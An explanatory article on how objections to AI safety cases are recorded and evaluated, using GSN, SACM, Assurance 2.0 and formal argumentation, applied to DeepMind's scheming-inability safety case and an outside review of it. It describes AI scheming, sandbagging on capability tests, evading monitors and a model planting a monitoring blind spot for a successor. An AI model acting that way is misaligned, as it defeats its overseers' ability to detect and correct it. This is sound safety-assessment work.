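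The program gsn2x draws GSN diagrams from text files, in a format that its documentation page *Dialectic Extension* describes. In that format, the claim and the objection look like this:

```yaml
G1:
  text: A misaligned model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm
  supportedBy: Sn1

Sn1:
  text: Comparison with employees under ordinary oversight

CG1:
  text: Severe harm has happened without anyone having exceptional stealth
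  supportedBy: CSn1
  challenges: G1

CSn1:
  text: Reports on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024
```

- `G1:` begins the entry for a goal, here DeepMind's C1.1.1. The `text` line is the wording inside the box, and `supportedBy: Sn1` links the goal to its evidence.
- `Sn1:` begins the entry for a solution. Its `text` line names DeepMind's evidence, the comparison with employees.
- `CG1:` begins the entry for the counter-goal. Its `text` line is the objection, `supportedBy: CSn1` links the objection to its own evidence, and `challenges: G1` draws the dashed arrow to the disputed claim.
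- `CSn1:` begins the entry for the counter-solution, and its `text` line names the reports.

The listing currently shows a challenge that nobody has ruled on. If the team upholds the objection, the author adds the line `defeated: true` under G1, which puts a cross on the goal.

DeepMind could reply that the outage was an accident, whereas its safety case concerns harm by scheming. This reply accepts that the outage happened without exceptional stealth, and denies only that it counts against G1. It therefore belongs on the link between CG1 and G1:

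```yaml
CCSn1:
  nodeType: CounterSolution
  text: Passage limiting the safety case to harm by scheming
  challenges: G1 -> CG1
```

The `nodeType` line identifies the new element as a counter-solution, and `G1 -> CG1` represents the link between G1 and CG1. If the reply succeeds, the author adds `defeatedRelation: G1` under CG1 to put a cross on the link. The objector could still answer that G1, as worded, covers every kind of severe harm. DeepMind would then do better to narrow G1 than to add another layer of challenges.

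The author has to add and remove the crosses by hand, and can easily forget one. In the longer example in the gsn2x documentation, two goals are still marked as defeated even though the only challenges to them have failed. SCSC's version of the same example removes the crosses from both goals.

### The same objection in SACM and CAE

The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, maintains the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, a format for passing assurance cases between programs. The formal version, 2.3, dates from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 dates from September 2026.

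In SACM 2.3, OMG gives each link in the argument an `isCounter` setting, normally false, instead of defining a special element for objections. Changing it to true turns supporting evidence into counter-evidence, or a supporting claim into a counter-argument. In the DeepMind example, G1 and CG1 would both be claims, and the solutions would be references to evidence. The CrowdStrike reports support the objection, so the link from CSn1 to CG1 would be an ordinary one. Only the link from CG1 to G1 would have `isCounter` set to true. SACM also treats links as assertions, so DeepMind could counter the link from CG1 to G1 too. In SACM's own diagrams, a dot on each link represents the link itself, and a reviewer can point an objection at the dot.

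Each claim in SACM 2.3 also has one of six statuses, including "asserted" (the default), "assumed", "needsSupport" and "defeated". "needsSupport" marks a claim that needs more evidence or argument, and "defeated" marks one that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overcome. G1 would stay "asserted" during the dispute and become "defeated" if the team upheld the objection. DeepMind could change it to "needsSupport" in the meantime, but this would not tell readers that anyone had objected. Readers would have to look for counter links to find the open disputes in a case.

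A claim can have only one status at a time, so an author can't mark it as both assumed and defeated. In OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, a list of issues for the new version, Robert Martin of the research organisation MITRE objects that defeat is independent of the other statuses. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, a draft annex, accordingly allows any part of an argument to be marked as defeated. The proposed setting is true or false, but an author can leave it empty if nobody has decided yet, which would be a direct way to show that a dispute is open.

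CAE diagrams have separate nodes for claims, arguments and evidence, and the argument node explains the inference step. In Assurance 2.0, which builds on CAE, a reviewer attaches a defeater to the part in dispute. According to slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, each defeater has its own "subcase", a smaller argument that supports or refutes it. Barrett and colleagues' three counter-arguments to DeepMind's case could each be recorded as a defeater's subcase.

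SRI distinguishes "exact" defeaters, which negate what they attack, from "exploratory" ones. An exact defeater for G1 would be the claim that a misaligned model does *not* need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm, with the CrowdStrike outage placed underneath as support. This layout exposes a gap in the objection. The outage shows what people did by accident, so the objector still has to argue that a misaligned model could do something comparable. The GSN listing leaves this step implicit in the dashed arrow. If the reviewer enters the objection as an exploratory defeater, the team must eventually refute it or accept it as a residual risk. If they refute it, they can keep it in the case as commentary.

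### What the symbols leave out

The DeepMind listing doesn't record who objected, when, or how serious they thought the problem was. The GSN dialectic extension and SACM 2.3's counter links have no fields for this information, but an author can store it elsewhere in either notation. OMG's draft of SACM 2.4 would add more places for it.

| Information | GSN version 3 | SACM 2.3 | Draft of SACM 2.4 |
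|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Context element | Tagged value | Assessment identifier |
| When | Context element | Tagged value | Named value |
| How serious it is | Context element | Tagged value, or a claim about the objection | Named value |
| What reply the author gave | Challenge to the objection | Counter link | Counter link or replacement element |
| Who judged it | Accompanying text | Tagged value | Assessment identifier |
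| What evidence would settle it | Context element | Tagged value | Named value or "gap" |

GSN once had a "stakeholder" symbol, which named a party connected with a goal, and a "criterion" symbol, which stated what would count as enough support for the goal, such as tests covering 85% of a program's statements. SCSC now discourages both because a suitably worded context element can replace them. Authors attach context to goals and strategies but not to solutions, so an objector who wants to record a name and a date should write a counter-goal rather than rely on a counter-solution alone.

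A tagged value in SACM is a label with a value, such as "severity: high", which an author can attach to any element. Version 2.4 calls it a named value. The fields of Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards would fit in tagged values. But authors choose their own labels, so a program that recognises "severity" in one company's file may not recognise "seriousness" in another's. SACM 2.3 also allows a claim about another assertion, such as how much confidence it deserves. Recording an objection's severity as a claim would take more work, but the developer could then dispute it like any other claim.

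OMG's draft for version 2.4 goes further by allowing several assessors to disagree about the same case. Each would have an "assessment" with an identifier that can show who made it. Within their own assessments, assessors could remove or replace parts of the argument and mark parts to check again later. They could state whether they judged something defeated by opinion, by logic or by a rule. If they thought something was missing, they could record a gap, which would suit an objection like Barrett and colleagues' cloud outage.

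When an assessment includes several earlier ones, later judgements override earlier ones. The earlier assessments still exist, but a reader who sees only the combined result could mistake the last assessor's opinion for agreement. The proposal was still open on OMG's issue list. OMG's draft makes assessments a separate point of compliance, so a program might support the rest of SACM without them.

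### Tools and take-up

In 2021, SCSC called the use of dialectic arguments in assurance cases immature, with few public examples from real projects. It blamed a lack of awareness, methods and tools, as well as engineers' fear of adding work to a part of development that may already be under-resourced. The tool gsn2x now supports the GSN extension, so engineers can at least draw these diagrams without building their own tool.

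SCSC also cites an earlier computer tool for reviewing arguments, which safety engineers at the University of York evaluated. The model behind it let reviewers make a counter-argument, ask a question or demand a resolution. GSN's extension only lets them make a challenge, which must be a claim or a piece of evidence. A reviewer who doesn't understand what DeepMind means by "internal deployment" would have to rephrase the question as a claim, such as "the term is ambiguous".

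Moving diagrams between programs can cause problems too. In OMG's issue list, David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation reports that SACM 2.3 doesn't properly specify how to connect an explanation of the reasoning to an inference step. A program can't store such a diagram unambiguously using the specification alone. This matters for disagreements because an objection to an inference step often depends on that explanation.

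Anthropic writes its risk reports in prose, and METR recorded its disagreements with them in prose too. A reviewer who wanted a diagram could make one using SCSC's method for converting text, which involves highlighting the claims, evidence and assumptions, working out how they connect, and then drawing them. But the developer might not accept that the diagram represents its argument, and the two sides would then have to agree on the diagram before they could discuss the objections.

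### In the diagram or in a separate log

The best reason to put an objection in the diagram is that anyone who looks at the disputed claim will see it. Someone relying on G1 would find the CrowdStrike objection beside it, but might never open a separate log. Objectors also have to specify which part of the argument they dispute, which a comment in a log can leave vague. SCSC adds that keeping resolved challenges visible can stop people from raising the same questions again.

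However, the diagram soon gets crowded. The DeepMind example has two elements for the original argument and three for the dispute about it. A full safety case with dozens of objections would be hard to follow. SCSC suggests moving the objections to a linked side-argument, or using software that can hide them. Both make the main argument easier to read, but they bring back some of the risk that readers will miss an objection.

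Diagrams also tend to lose the history of an argument. SCSC expects that a team facing a strong challenge will usually restructure the argument rather than keep the defeated parts. If DeepMind accepted the objection and replaced G1 with a narrower claim, CG1 would have nothing left to challenge, and the author might delete both G1 and CG1. Later readers would see the narrower claim without knowing why DeepMind had narrowed it. Old versions of the file would still contain the objection, but readers would have to know to look for it. SCSC is particularly concerned about comments that a team rejects with reasons, because these may not change the argument.

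A log can keep all of this, including names, dates and rejected comments, as long as each entry identifies the part of the argument it concerns. GSN version 3 makes this easier by requiring an identifier for every element. An entry should also give the version of the argument, since an author can reword G1 without changing its identifier.

It is sensible to record objections in both the diagram and the log, using the same identifier in each. Open objections belong in the diagram because someone may be about to act on the claims they dispute. The log can hold the details, and it keeps a record of the objection even if the team deletes the disputed claim. If DeepMind narrowed G1 to harm by scheming, it could remove CG1 from the diagram, and the reason for the change would still be in the log.

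## Working out what an objection does to the conclusion

An objection attacks one part of a safety case, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether the top claim still stands. GSN leaves this to expert judgement. Assurance 2.0 has explicit rules for tracing how far a doubt spreads up the argument. Abstract argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence research, has explicit rules for identifying which arguments survive one another's attacks.

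### How a doubt spreads

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the first set of rules. A reviewer who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to the suspect part of the diagram. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone later investigates it and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a defeater with a more specific claim, such as that the justification for a step is inadequate. The investigation goes into the defeater's subcase. A second defeater can then attack the first one or part of its subcase.

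Every claim, including the claim a defeater makes, is true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument does not currently establish the claim, either because something is missing or because someone has challenged it. The calculation starts at the bottom of the argument and moves up:

- An assumption counts as true if the author has marked and justified it as one. Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
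- A claim that only reports a measurement, such as a test score, is true if the evidence is there.
- A claim about what the measurement means is true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and otherwise unsupported.
- A claim that rests on several sub-claims is true if all of them are true, and otherwise unsupported. They usually include a "side-claim", which states why the others are enough.
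- A defeater whose claim is false has no effect. If its claim is true or unsupported, the claim under attack becomes unsupported, however good the evidence for it.

A defeater that points at an inference step or a piece of evidence affects the claim directly above.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks in which one doubt can affect claims far beyond the one it targets. One claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on sub-claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency protocol. The evidence for the sub-claim about the protocol is a successful test, along with a side-claim that the test represented real conditions. A defeater for the side-claim is that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure.

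Until someone refutes it, that defeater leaves the side-claim unsupported, along with the sub-claim about the protocol, the seven-day claim, the claim that the system poses no risk from novel cyberattacks, and every claim above that one. The sub-claim about monitoring is unaffected, so the developer can see which part of the argument needs work.

The label "false" doesn't pass from a premise to the conclusion in the same way. Suppose the protocol definitely doesn't work. The argument was that the model goes offline in time *if* the protocol and the other measures work. Inferring that the model will stay online would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, since an engineer might still switch it off. The seven-day claim is therefore unsupported rather than false.

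One drawback is that "unsupported" covers two different situations. If the defeater's claim is true, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is itself unsupported, someone needs to finish investigating it. Readers have to look at the defeater to find out which situation applies.

### Exact defeaters

An exact defeater negates its target, which must be a claim or another defeater with no subcase of its own. The target is false if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, and unsupported if the defeater is unsupported. Whoever writes the case has to mark a defeater as exact, because the software that supports Assurance 2.0 doesn't interpret the wording of claims.

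Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate exact and ordinary defeaters with a newly installed light. The top claim, that the light is OK, rests on sub-claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. There is also a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. An ordinary defeater for the side-claim is that any of the three parts might work now but fail soon.

An exact defeater answers the claim that the bulb will soon wear out. It states that the bulb has a long life, on the evidence that the bulb is an LED, and this makes the original claim false. But nobody has investigated whether the switch or the wiring will fail, so the ordinary defeater remains unsupported, and the side-claim and the top claim become unsupported too. Whoever wrote the case should then expand it to cover future failures.

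The difference between ordinary and exact defeaters also determines whether a reply to an objection works. If a developer answers an objection with an ordinary defeater and the reply turns out to be true, the objection becomes unsupported under the rules, not false. An unsupported objection still makes its target unsupported, so the reply doesn't restore the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say elsewhere that a successful reply of this kind refutes the objection, but under their summary of the rules it does not. To restore the claim, the developer has to show that the objection is false, with an exact defeater or with evidence that contradicts it.

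Eliminative argumentation has a similar problem. In Assurance 2.0, an author can use this method by attaching the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim that it is safe, and then ruling out each possible fault. Any one fault would make the system unsafe, so the author joins the faults with "or". Under the rule for "or" steps, the defeater is true if any fault is real, and unsupported otherwise. Ruling out every fault on a complete list therefore leaves the defeater unsupported, when it should be false.

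Both problems look fixable, for example by letting "false" spread upward when the sub-claims together are equivalent to the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues agree this would be legitimate, but their software doesn't do it. In May 2024 the software did not yet support reasoning with "false" at all, so few users can have encountered either problem.

### Indefeasible confidence

A finished case in Assurance 2.0 must justify "indefeasible" confidence in its top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, explain that the support must be strong enough, and objections treated thoroughly enough, that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". A correct conclusion can still be defeasible, for example if a developer correctly concludes that a model is safe but relies on a test that a reviewer could easily discredit.

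The standard also covers when to stop looking for objections. People don't have to answer doubts that aren't credible, and they can accept a credible doubt as a residual doubt if it is too minor to affect the decision.

This standard is very hard for AI developers to meet. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They had aircraft flight control and nuclear power in mind. In the earlier report, they warn that developers of systems that use machine learning may be unable to find reasons for such confidence after the system is built, because these systems lack the structure and design that could provide them. A frontier developer using Assurance 2.0 should therefore expect to leave many claims unsupported or to state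 narrower ones.

### Arguments as points and attacks as arrows

Abstract argumentation uses a much simpler model. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, drawn as points and arrows. The calculation does not use what an argument says or how good the evidence for it is.

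Dung's guiding principle is the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." In his example, A and B come from countries at war and argue about who is blocking negotiations. A blames B's government for not recognising A's. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either. Neither has the advantage until A says that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If B has no answer, A wins the argument.

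To make this precise, take any set S of arguments:

- S is *conflict-free* if nothing in S attacks anything in S.
- S *defends* an argument if S attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in that no larger admissible set contains it.

A preferred extension is a position that someone could hold consistently and defend against every attack. A dispute can have several.

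The *grounded extension* is more cautious, and every dispute has exactly one. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set ∅ and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes:

∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), …

For a finite dispute, the grounded extension is the set of arguments accepted by repeating a simple process until it adds nothing new. The first step accepts every argument that nothing attacks. Each later step adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted. If every argument in the dispute is attacked, the first step accepts nothing and the grounded extension is empty.

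### A dispute that stays open

In this invented example, a developer has tested whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and a reviewer is not convinced.

- A (developer): the model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack, because it failed tests of them.
- B (reviewer): the model held back on those tests.
- C (developer): the model did not hold back, because extra training would have brought out any hidden skills, and its scores did not rise.

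Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C defends A against B, so F({C}) = {A, C}, and applying F again changes nothing. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, so A is accepted despite B's objection.

The reviewer now adds another argument:

- D (reviewer): the extra training was too brief to bring out hidden skills.

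C and D contradict each other about the training, so each attacks the other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B, D}. In the first, C defends the set by attacking both B and D. In the second, D defends the set by attacking C, the only argument that attacks B or D. The set {A, D} isn't admissible, because neither A nor D attacks B.

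This formally represents an unresolved dispute. The developer's and reviewer's positions are each consistent, and each contains an answer to every attack on it. A cautious reader would not yet accept any of the arguments. If the developer showed that the same training had brought out skills that engineers had deliberately hidden in a similar model, this would be a new argument, E, against D. If nobody could answer E, the grounded extension would become {A, C, E}, and A would be accepted again.

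The result depends heavily on which arrows someone draws. If the reviewer doesn't accept that C answers D, only D attacks C. D then has no attacker, the grounded extension is {B, D}, and A is rejected. If C attacks D but D doesn't attack C, A is accepted. The same four arguments can therefore leave A accepted, rejected or undecided, and the parties may well also disagree about which arrows to draw.

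Assurance 2.0 gives somewhat different results for this dispute. The table covers the case where the evidence for A would be good enough if nobody had objected, B and D are ordinary defeaters with no subcases, and C is an exact defeater with good evidence.

| State of the dispute | A in Assurance 2.0 | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | True | {A} | {A} |
| B attacks A | Unsupported | {B} | {B} |
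| C attacks B | True | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| C and D attack each other | Unsupported | Empty | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| D attacks C, and C doesn't attack D | Unsupported | {B, D} | {B, D} |

Assurance 2.0 calculates upward from the bottom of the argument, so it has no starting point when two arguments attack each other. The author would have to attach D to C and put any reply beneath D. A is unsupported until someone refutes D, even if the developer has a plausible reply. Dung's method distinguishes a defeated argument from one still in dispute.

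However, Dung's method treats B as accepted if nobody has answered it. Assurance 2.0 would treat B as unsupported, because nobody has investigated it. "Unsupported" seems a better description of an objection raised a minute ago.

B is an undercutting defeater, so even if it succeeds, neither method would treat that as proof that the model is dangerous.

### When the parties agree on every fact

Bench-Capon (2002) observed that some disputes seem irreconcilable even though both sides agree on the facts, can reason properly and want the truth. Dung's method represents such a dispute as two preferred extensions, which is accurate but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

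*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) adds a set of values to Dung's framework and assigns each argument the value it promotes. In its example, one side of a tax debate wants higher taxes to promote equality, and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both may agree that each policy would have its intended effect and that both effects are good, and still disagree about which matters more.

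People who rank the values in the same order form an "audience". An attack by argument X on argument Y succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks Y's value above X's:

X defeats Y if X attacks Y and value(Y) is not preferred to value(X).

The attack succeeds if the two arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. After removing the attacks that fail, each audience can work out its preferred extensions as before. Bench-Capon proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

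Suppose a developer and a regulator are discussing a model that finds flaws in software. They agree that releasing it now would let hospitals fix dangerous flaws three months sooner. They also agree that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals would get past its safeguards and cause a major outage, and that three more months of work would remove this risk.

- P: release the model now, so that hospitals can fix the flaws sooner. Value: benefit to users.
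- Q: wait three months, to avoid the risk of an outage. Value: preventing disasters.

P and Q attack each other. The developer ranks benefit to users higher, so Q's attack on P fails and the developer accepts {P}. The regulator ranks preventing disasters higher and accepts {Q}. More testing to refine the 1 in 1,000 figure won't settle the disagreement, because neither side disputes the figure. The two sides would do better to discuss the ranking, or to let someone with the authority to set priorities decide.

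New facts can still end the dispute if they remove one of the arguments. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, so nobody can reject a fact by preferring another value. Suppose the developer finishes the safeguards early and both sides agree that the risk is gone. This gives a factual argument, R, that attacks Q. R succeeds for both audiences, so both accept {P, R}, even though they still rank the values differently.

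Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it, and "subjectively acceptable" if only some do. Before R was added, both P and Q were subjectively acceptable. Afterwards, P is objectively acceptable and Q is "indefensible", meaning no audience accepts it.

An argument can be objectively acceptable even if someone has attacked it. In an example Bench-Capon takes from legal philosophy, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin and takes some from Carla's house. His justification is that people may use others' property to save their lives. One objection is that this infringes Carla's property rights, and the reply is that it doesn't if Hal compensates her. Someone who ranks life above property dismisses the objection because it rests on the lower value, while someone who ranks property first accepts the reply, which defeats the objection. Both conclude that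 Hal was justified.

A record that included each argument's value would help readers see whether the parties need more evidence or a decision about priorities. But the method doesn't take amounts into account. A regulator who ranks preventing disasters above benefit to users would accept Q whether the chance of an outage were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, but few real regulators would do that. The parties may also disagree about which arguments are factual. If the developer's 1 in 1,000 is only an estimate, calling it a fact would give it authority that the regulator may not accept.

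### Why Assurance 2.0 doesn't use Dung's method

Bloomfield and Rushby considered abstract argumentation and found no "direct application for its methods" in assurance cases, mainly because it has a different purpose. Researchers in that field want to know what to conclude while arguments conflict. In Assurance 2.0, nobody is supposed to conclude anything from a case with unresolved defeaters, and the developer only needs to know which parts are in dispute to fix them. Bloomfield and Rushby did adapt the field's idea of marking arguments as accepted or rejected into their three values.

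Carneades is a program for dialectical reasoning, or reasoning through debate. Users can enter arguments for and against a conclusion and give weights to the premises. One of its standards of proof, the preponderance of evidence, requires at least one surviving argument for the conclusion that outweighs every surviving argument against it. Another research team built on these ideas, and Astah GSN, a commercial program for drawing GSN diagrams, uses the result. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is useful to mark parts of an argument as accepted or rejected, but they want a finished case to contain no unresolved contradictions, so there should be no opposing arguments left to weigh.

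Bloomfield's colleague Shankar summarized the general view as "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues accept that evaluators may still want to see which opposing views the developer considered, and their software can show or hide refuted defeaters.

This reasoning works well when the developer can fix every problem before anyone has to decide. It works less well when a competent developer and a competent reviewer still disagree on the day of the decision. When evaluators aren't persuaded by the developer's informal reply to a defeater, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that each side build a subcase for its view, and they expect the investigation to show eventually whether the defeater is true. But the decision may come first, and no investigation will settle the dispute if the parties differ only in how they rank values.

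A team could use both approaches, since they serve different purposes. It could apply the rules of Assurance 2.0 to find which claims a release decision can't yet rely on. If a dispute persists, it could list the preferred extensions to show which arguments each side accepts together, and note any difference in values. Assurance 2.0 is probably the better choice for a team that wants only one method, because its rules cover the whole structure from evidence to top claim, while Dung's arrows represent attacks but not support.

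### Weak evidence and frivolous objections

Neither set of rules weighs evidence. In Dung's original method, an unanswered objection based on a rumour can defeat a conclusion backed by a thousand careful tests. Dung recognised that the theory needed a way to show that arguments differ in strength, according to *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023). Bench-Capon's values don't fill this gap, because they represent how much an audience cares about something, not how likely a claim is to be true.

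In Assurance 2.0, people weigh the evidence before they apply the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Suppose a dangerous model would fail a test 80% of the time because the test is poor, and a harmless one would fail it 96% of the time. A harmless model is then only 1.2 times as likely to fail, so failure is weak evidence for the claim that a model is harmless. People have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim to count as true. After that, the rules treat barely sufficient evidence and overwhelming evidence alike.

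The rules also apply in the same way however plausible a defeater is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used a language model to estimate the probability that each of several defeaters to the cyberattack argument would hold up. The estimate was 73% for a defeater about datasets held by attackers and 19% for one about models that scheme and get around fine-tuning. Both defeaters leave the claims they attack unsupported unless someone refutes them, though the percentages could help a developer decide which to investigate first.

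Bloomfield and Rushby calculate numerical confidence only for cases that have already passed the logical test. In the more cautious of their two methods, the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in everything beneath it. If 40 pieces of evidence each deserve 99% confidence, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 60%. They say the absolute values mean little, and recommend using the numbers to compare arguments or decide where more work is needed.

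Methods differ on whether answering an objection should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised it. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a refuted defeater has no effect on the claim. In eliminative argumentation, removing a doubt adds to confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. Both answers seem reasonable in different cases, since refuting a serious objection with new evidence should raise confidence, but pointing out that the objector misread a table should only return it to its earlier level.

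Frivolous objections cause the most practical trouble. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can make the top claim unsupported by attaching "I think there is something wrong here" to any claim it depends on, without giving a reason. In Dung's method, an unanswered frivolous objection defeats its target outright. Bloomfield and colleagues say that people must judge whether a defeater bears on what it attacks, but the calculation treats every defeater in the diagram as if it does.

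This strictness is useful while a developer is building a case, because nobody can forget a doubt or outvote it. But it also makes it easy for an opponent to delay the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore offer a shortcut for objections that would be tedious to refute in full. A developer who is satisfied that a defeater fails can explain why, leave the refutation incomplete and mark the defeater as "addressed", which removes its effect on the calculation. This deals with frivolous objections quickly, but a developer could dismiss a serious one in the same way, so reviewers need to read the explanations as well as the result.

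## How reviewers and AI models find objections

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an online article, raises the worry that asking people to argue for safety encourages them to reason towards that answer instead of assessing the risk. But writing the argument can also expose its weak points. Joshua Clymer, whom the article quotes, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they clarify researchers' thinking. Thinking about them led Clymer to realize that a fault may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in deployment.

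### Arguing that the system is unsafe

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that a system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports on a review that followed this advice, and describes the approach as one of the most powerful ways to counter an author's confirmation bias.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) goes further and recommends that companies and regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". The comparison is a little misleading, because a defendant goes free if the prosecution fails, but a failed risk case doesn't show that the system is safe. Whoever made it may have lacked access to the evidence.

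The opponent may not have to prove much, either. On Clymer and colleagues' definition, a safety case has to show that the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold. If the threshold were 0.1%, a risk case would succeed by showing that the probability was 0.2%. The burden of proof stays with the developer if it still has to make a safety case. But Feakins and colleagues say the inventors of risk cases intended them to replace safety cases. If that happened, a system could pass because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

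A counter-case can claim less than a risk case, by arguing only that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues set out, in the spirit of Leveson, to show that DeepMind's model was unsafe to deploy, but their three counter-cases argue only that DeepMind hasn't ruled out severe harm. That is easier than showing that severe harm will happen, and it is enough to block a deployment if the developer has the burden of proof.

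### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

The team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations. Some had never worked on a safety case, while Bloomfield had co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

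After some background reading, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing them, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined the case's purpose and scope and checked its diagram against the guidance for CAE. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and criticised each other's work. DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters on the published list. One of the new ones is that DeepMind gave no evidence from real operations for its assumption that human oversight would work.

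The reviewers also drew up their own description of the system, because DeepMind hadn't published one. DeepMind had treated the system as a model with people overseeing it. The reviewers' version has eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one component, the language model.

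Next they brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail. In one, a misaligned model that writes code for DeepMind leaves a small blind spot in a monitoring tool, and a more capable successor exploits it months later. In another, the model has no bad intentions, but staff gradually hand over so much work that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

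The reviewers also found a problem with how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind meant it to cover the model's immediate successors within four months. But the argument relies on the model lacking some abilities in planning and in understanding its situation, and AI companies are always trying to improve those abilities because customers want them. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observation would invalidate it.

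It is hard to tell how much the structured method contributed, because no other team reviewed the same case without it. When the reviewers went back to their first notes, they found that they had collectively already spotted many of the problems. The notes also contained some significant points that nobody had developed since, such as the possibility that a model might be partly capable of scheming. The later steps seem to have been more useful for developing objections than for finding them.

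### Does an accident refute a claim about scheming?

The reviewers looked for direct counterexamples to DeepMind's claim about top human-level stealth and described two in detail. One was the CrowdStrike outage, which hit 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In the other, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change that the ordinary controls failed to stop, and nobody had to act covertly.

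The Knight Capital case doesn't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion if nobody is hurt. So it can't refute a claim about severe harm, though it does illustrate how such a failure happens.

The CrowdStrike outage was large enough to count as severe harm, and CrowdStrike's staff caused it by accident. It therefore contradicts the claim in DeepMind's diagram, as worded, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. But it doesn't contradict the comparison with employees in DeepMind's text, which covers only sabotage and takeovers of the company.

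The outage is still relevant evidence even if DeepMind limits its argument to scheming. A saboteur could have submitted the same update on purpose. Checks that missed it as a mistake would probably have missed it as an attack, and disguising the motive would have taken little skill. But the outage was one failure among a vast number of updates that did no such damage. It doesn't show how many attempts a saboteur would need, whether a run of suspicious "mistakes" would expose the saboteur, or whether a model could predict which flaw would get through.

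The outage therefore makes DeepMind's claim less plausible but doesn't refute it. It is better evidence against the inference from human employees to AI systems, so it is an undercutting defeater, not the rebutting defeater the reviewers had been looking for.

They mention a more suitable example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale disclosed that it had lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that a trader had hidden. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that the trader was exceptionally good at hiding things. The two sides would then have to settle what "top human-level stealth" means, which the safety case doesn't define precisely.

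### Grading the evidence

Two of the reviewers graded DeepMind's test results with Assurance 2.0's comparison of likelihoods. They used five grades, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers, because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| What the evidence has to support | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model did badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
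| The tasks reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks that ability | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. One required the model to hide the evidence of a forbidden action, and the other required it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A very stealthy model should have done better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The other tests were less informative. In a long test of strategic rule-breaking, for example, the model could have failed because it planned badly.

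DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all of them because it lacked persistence or skill with tools, even if it understood its situation well.

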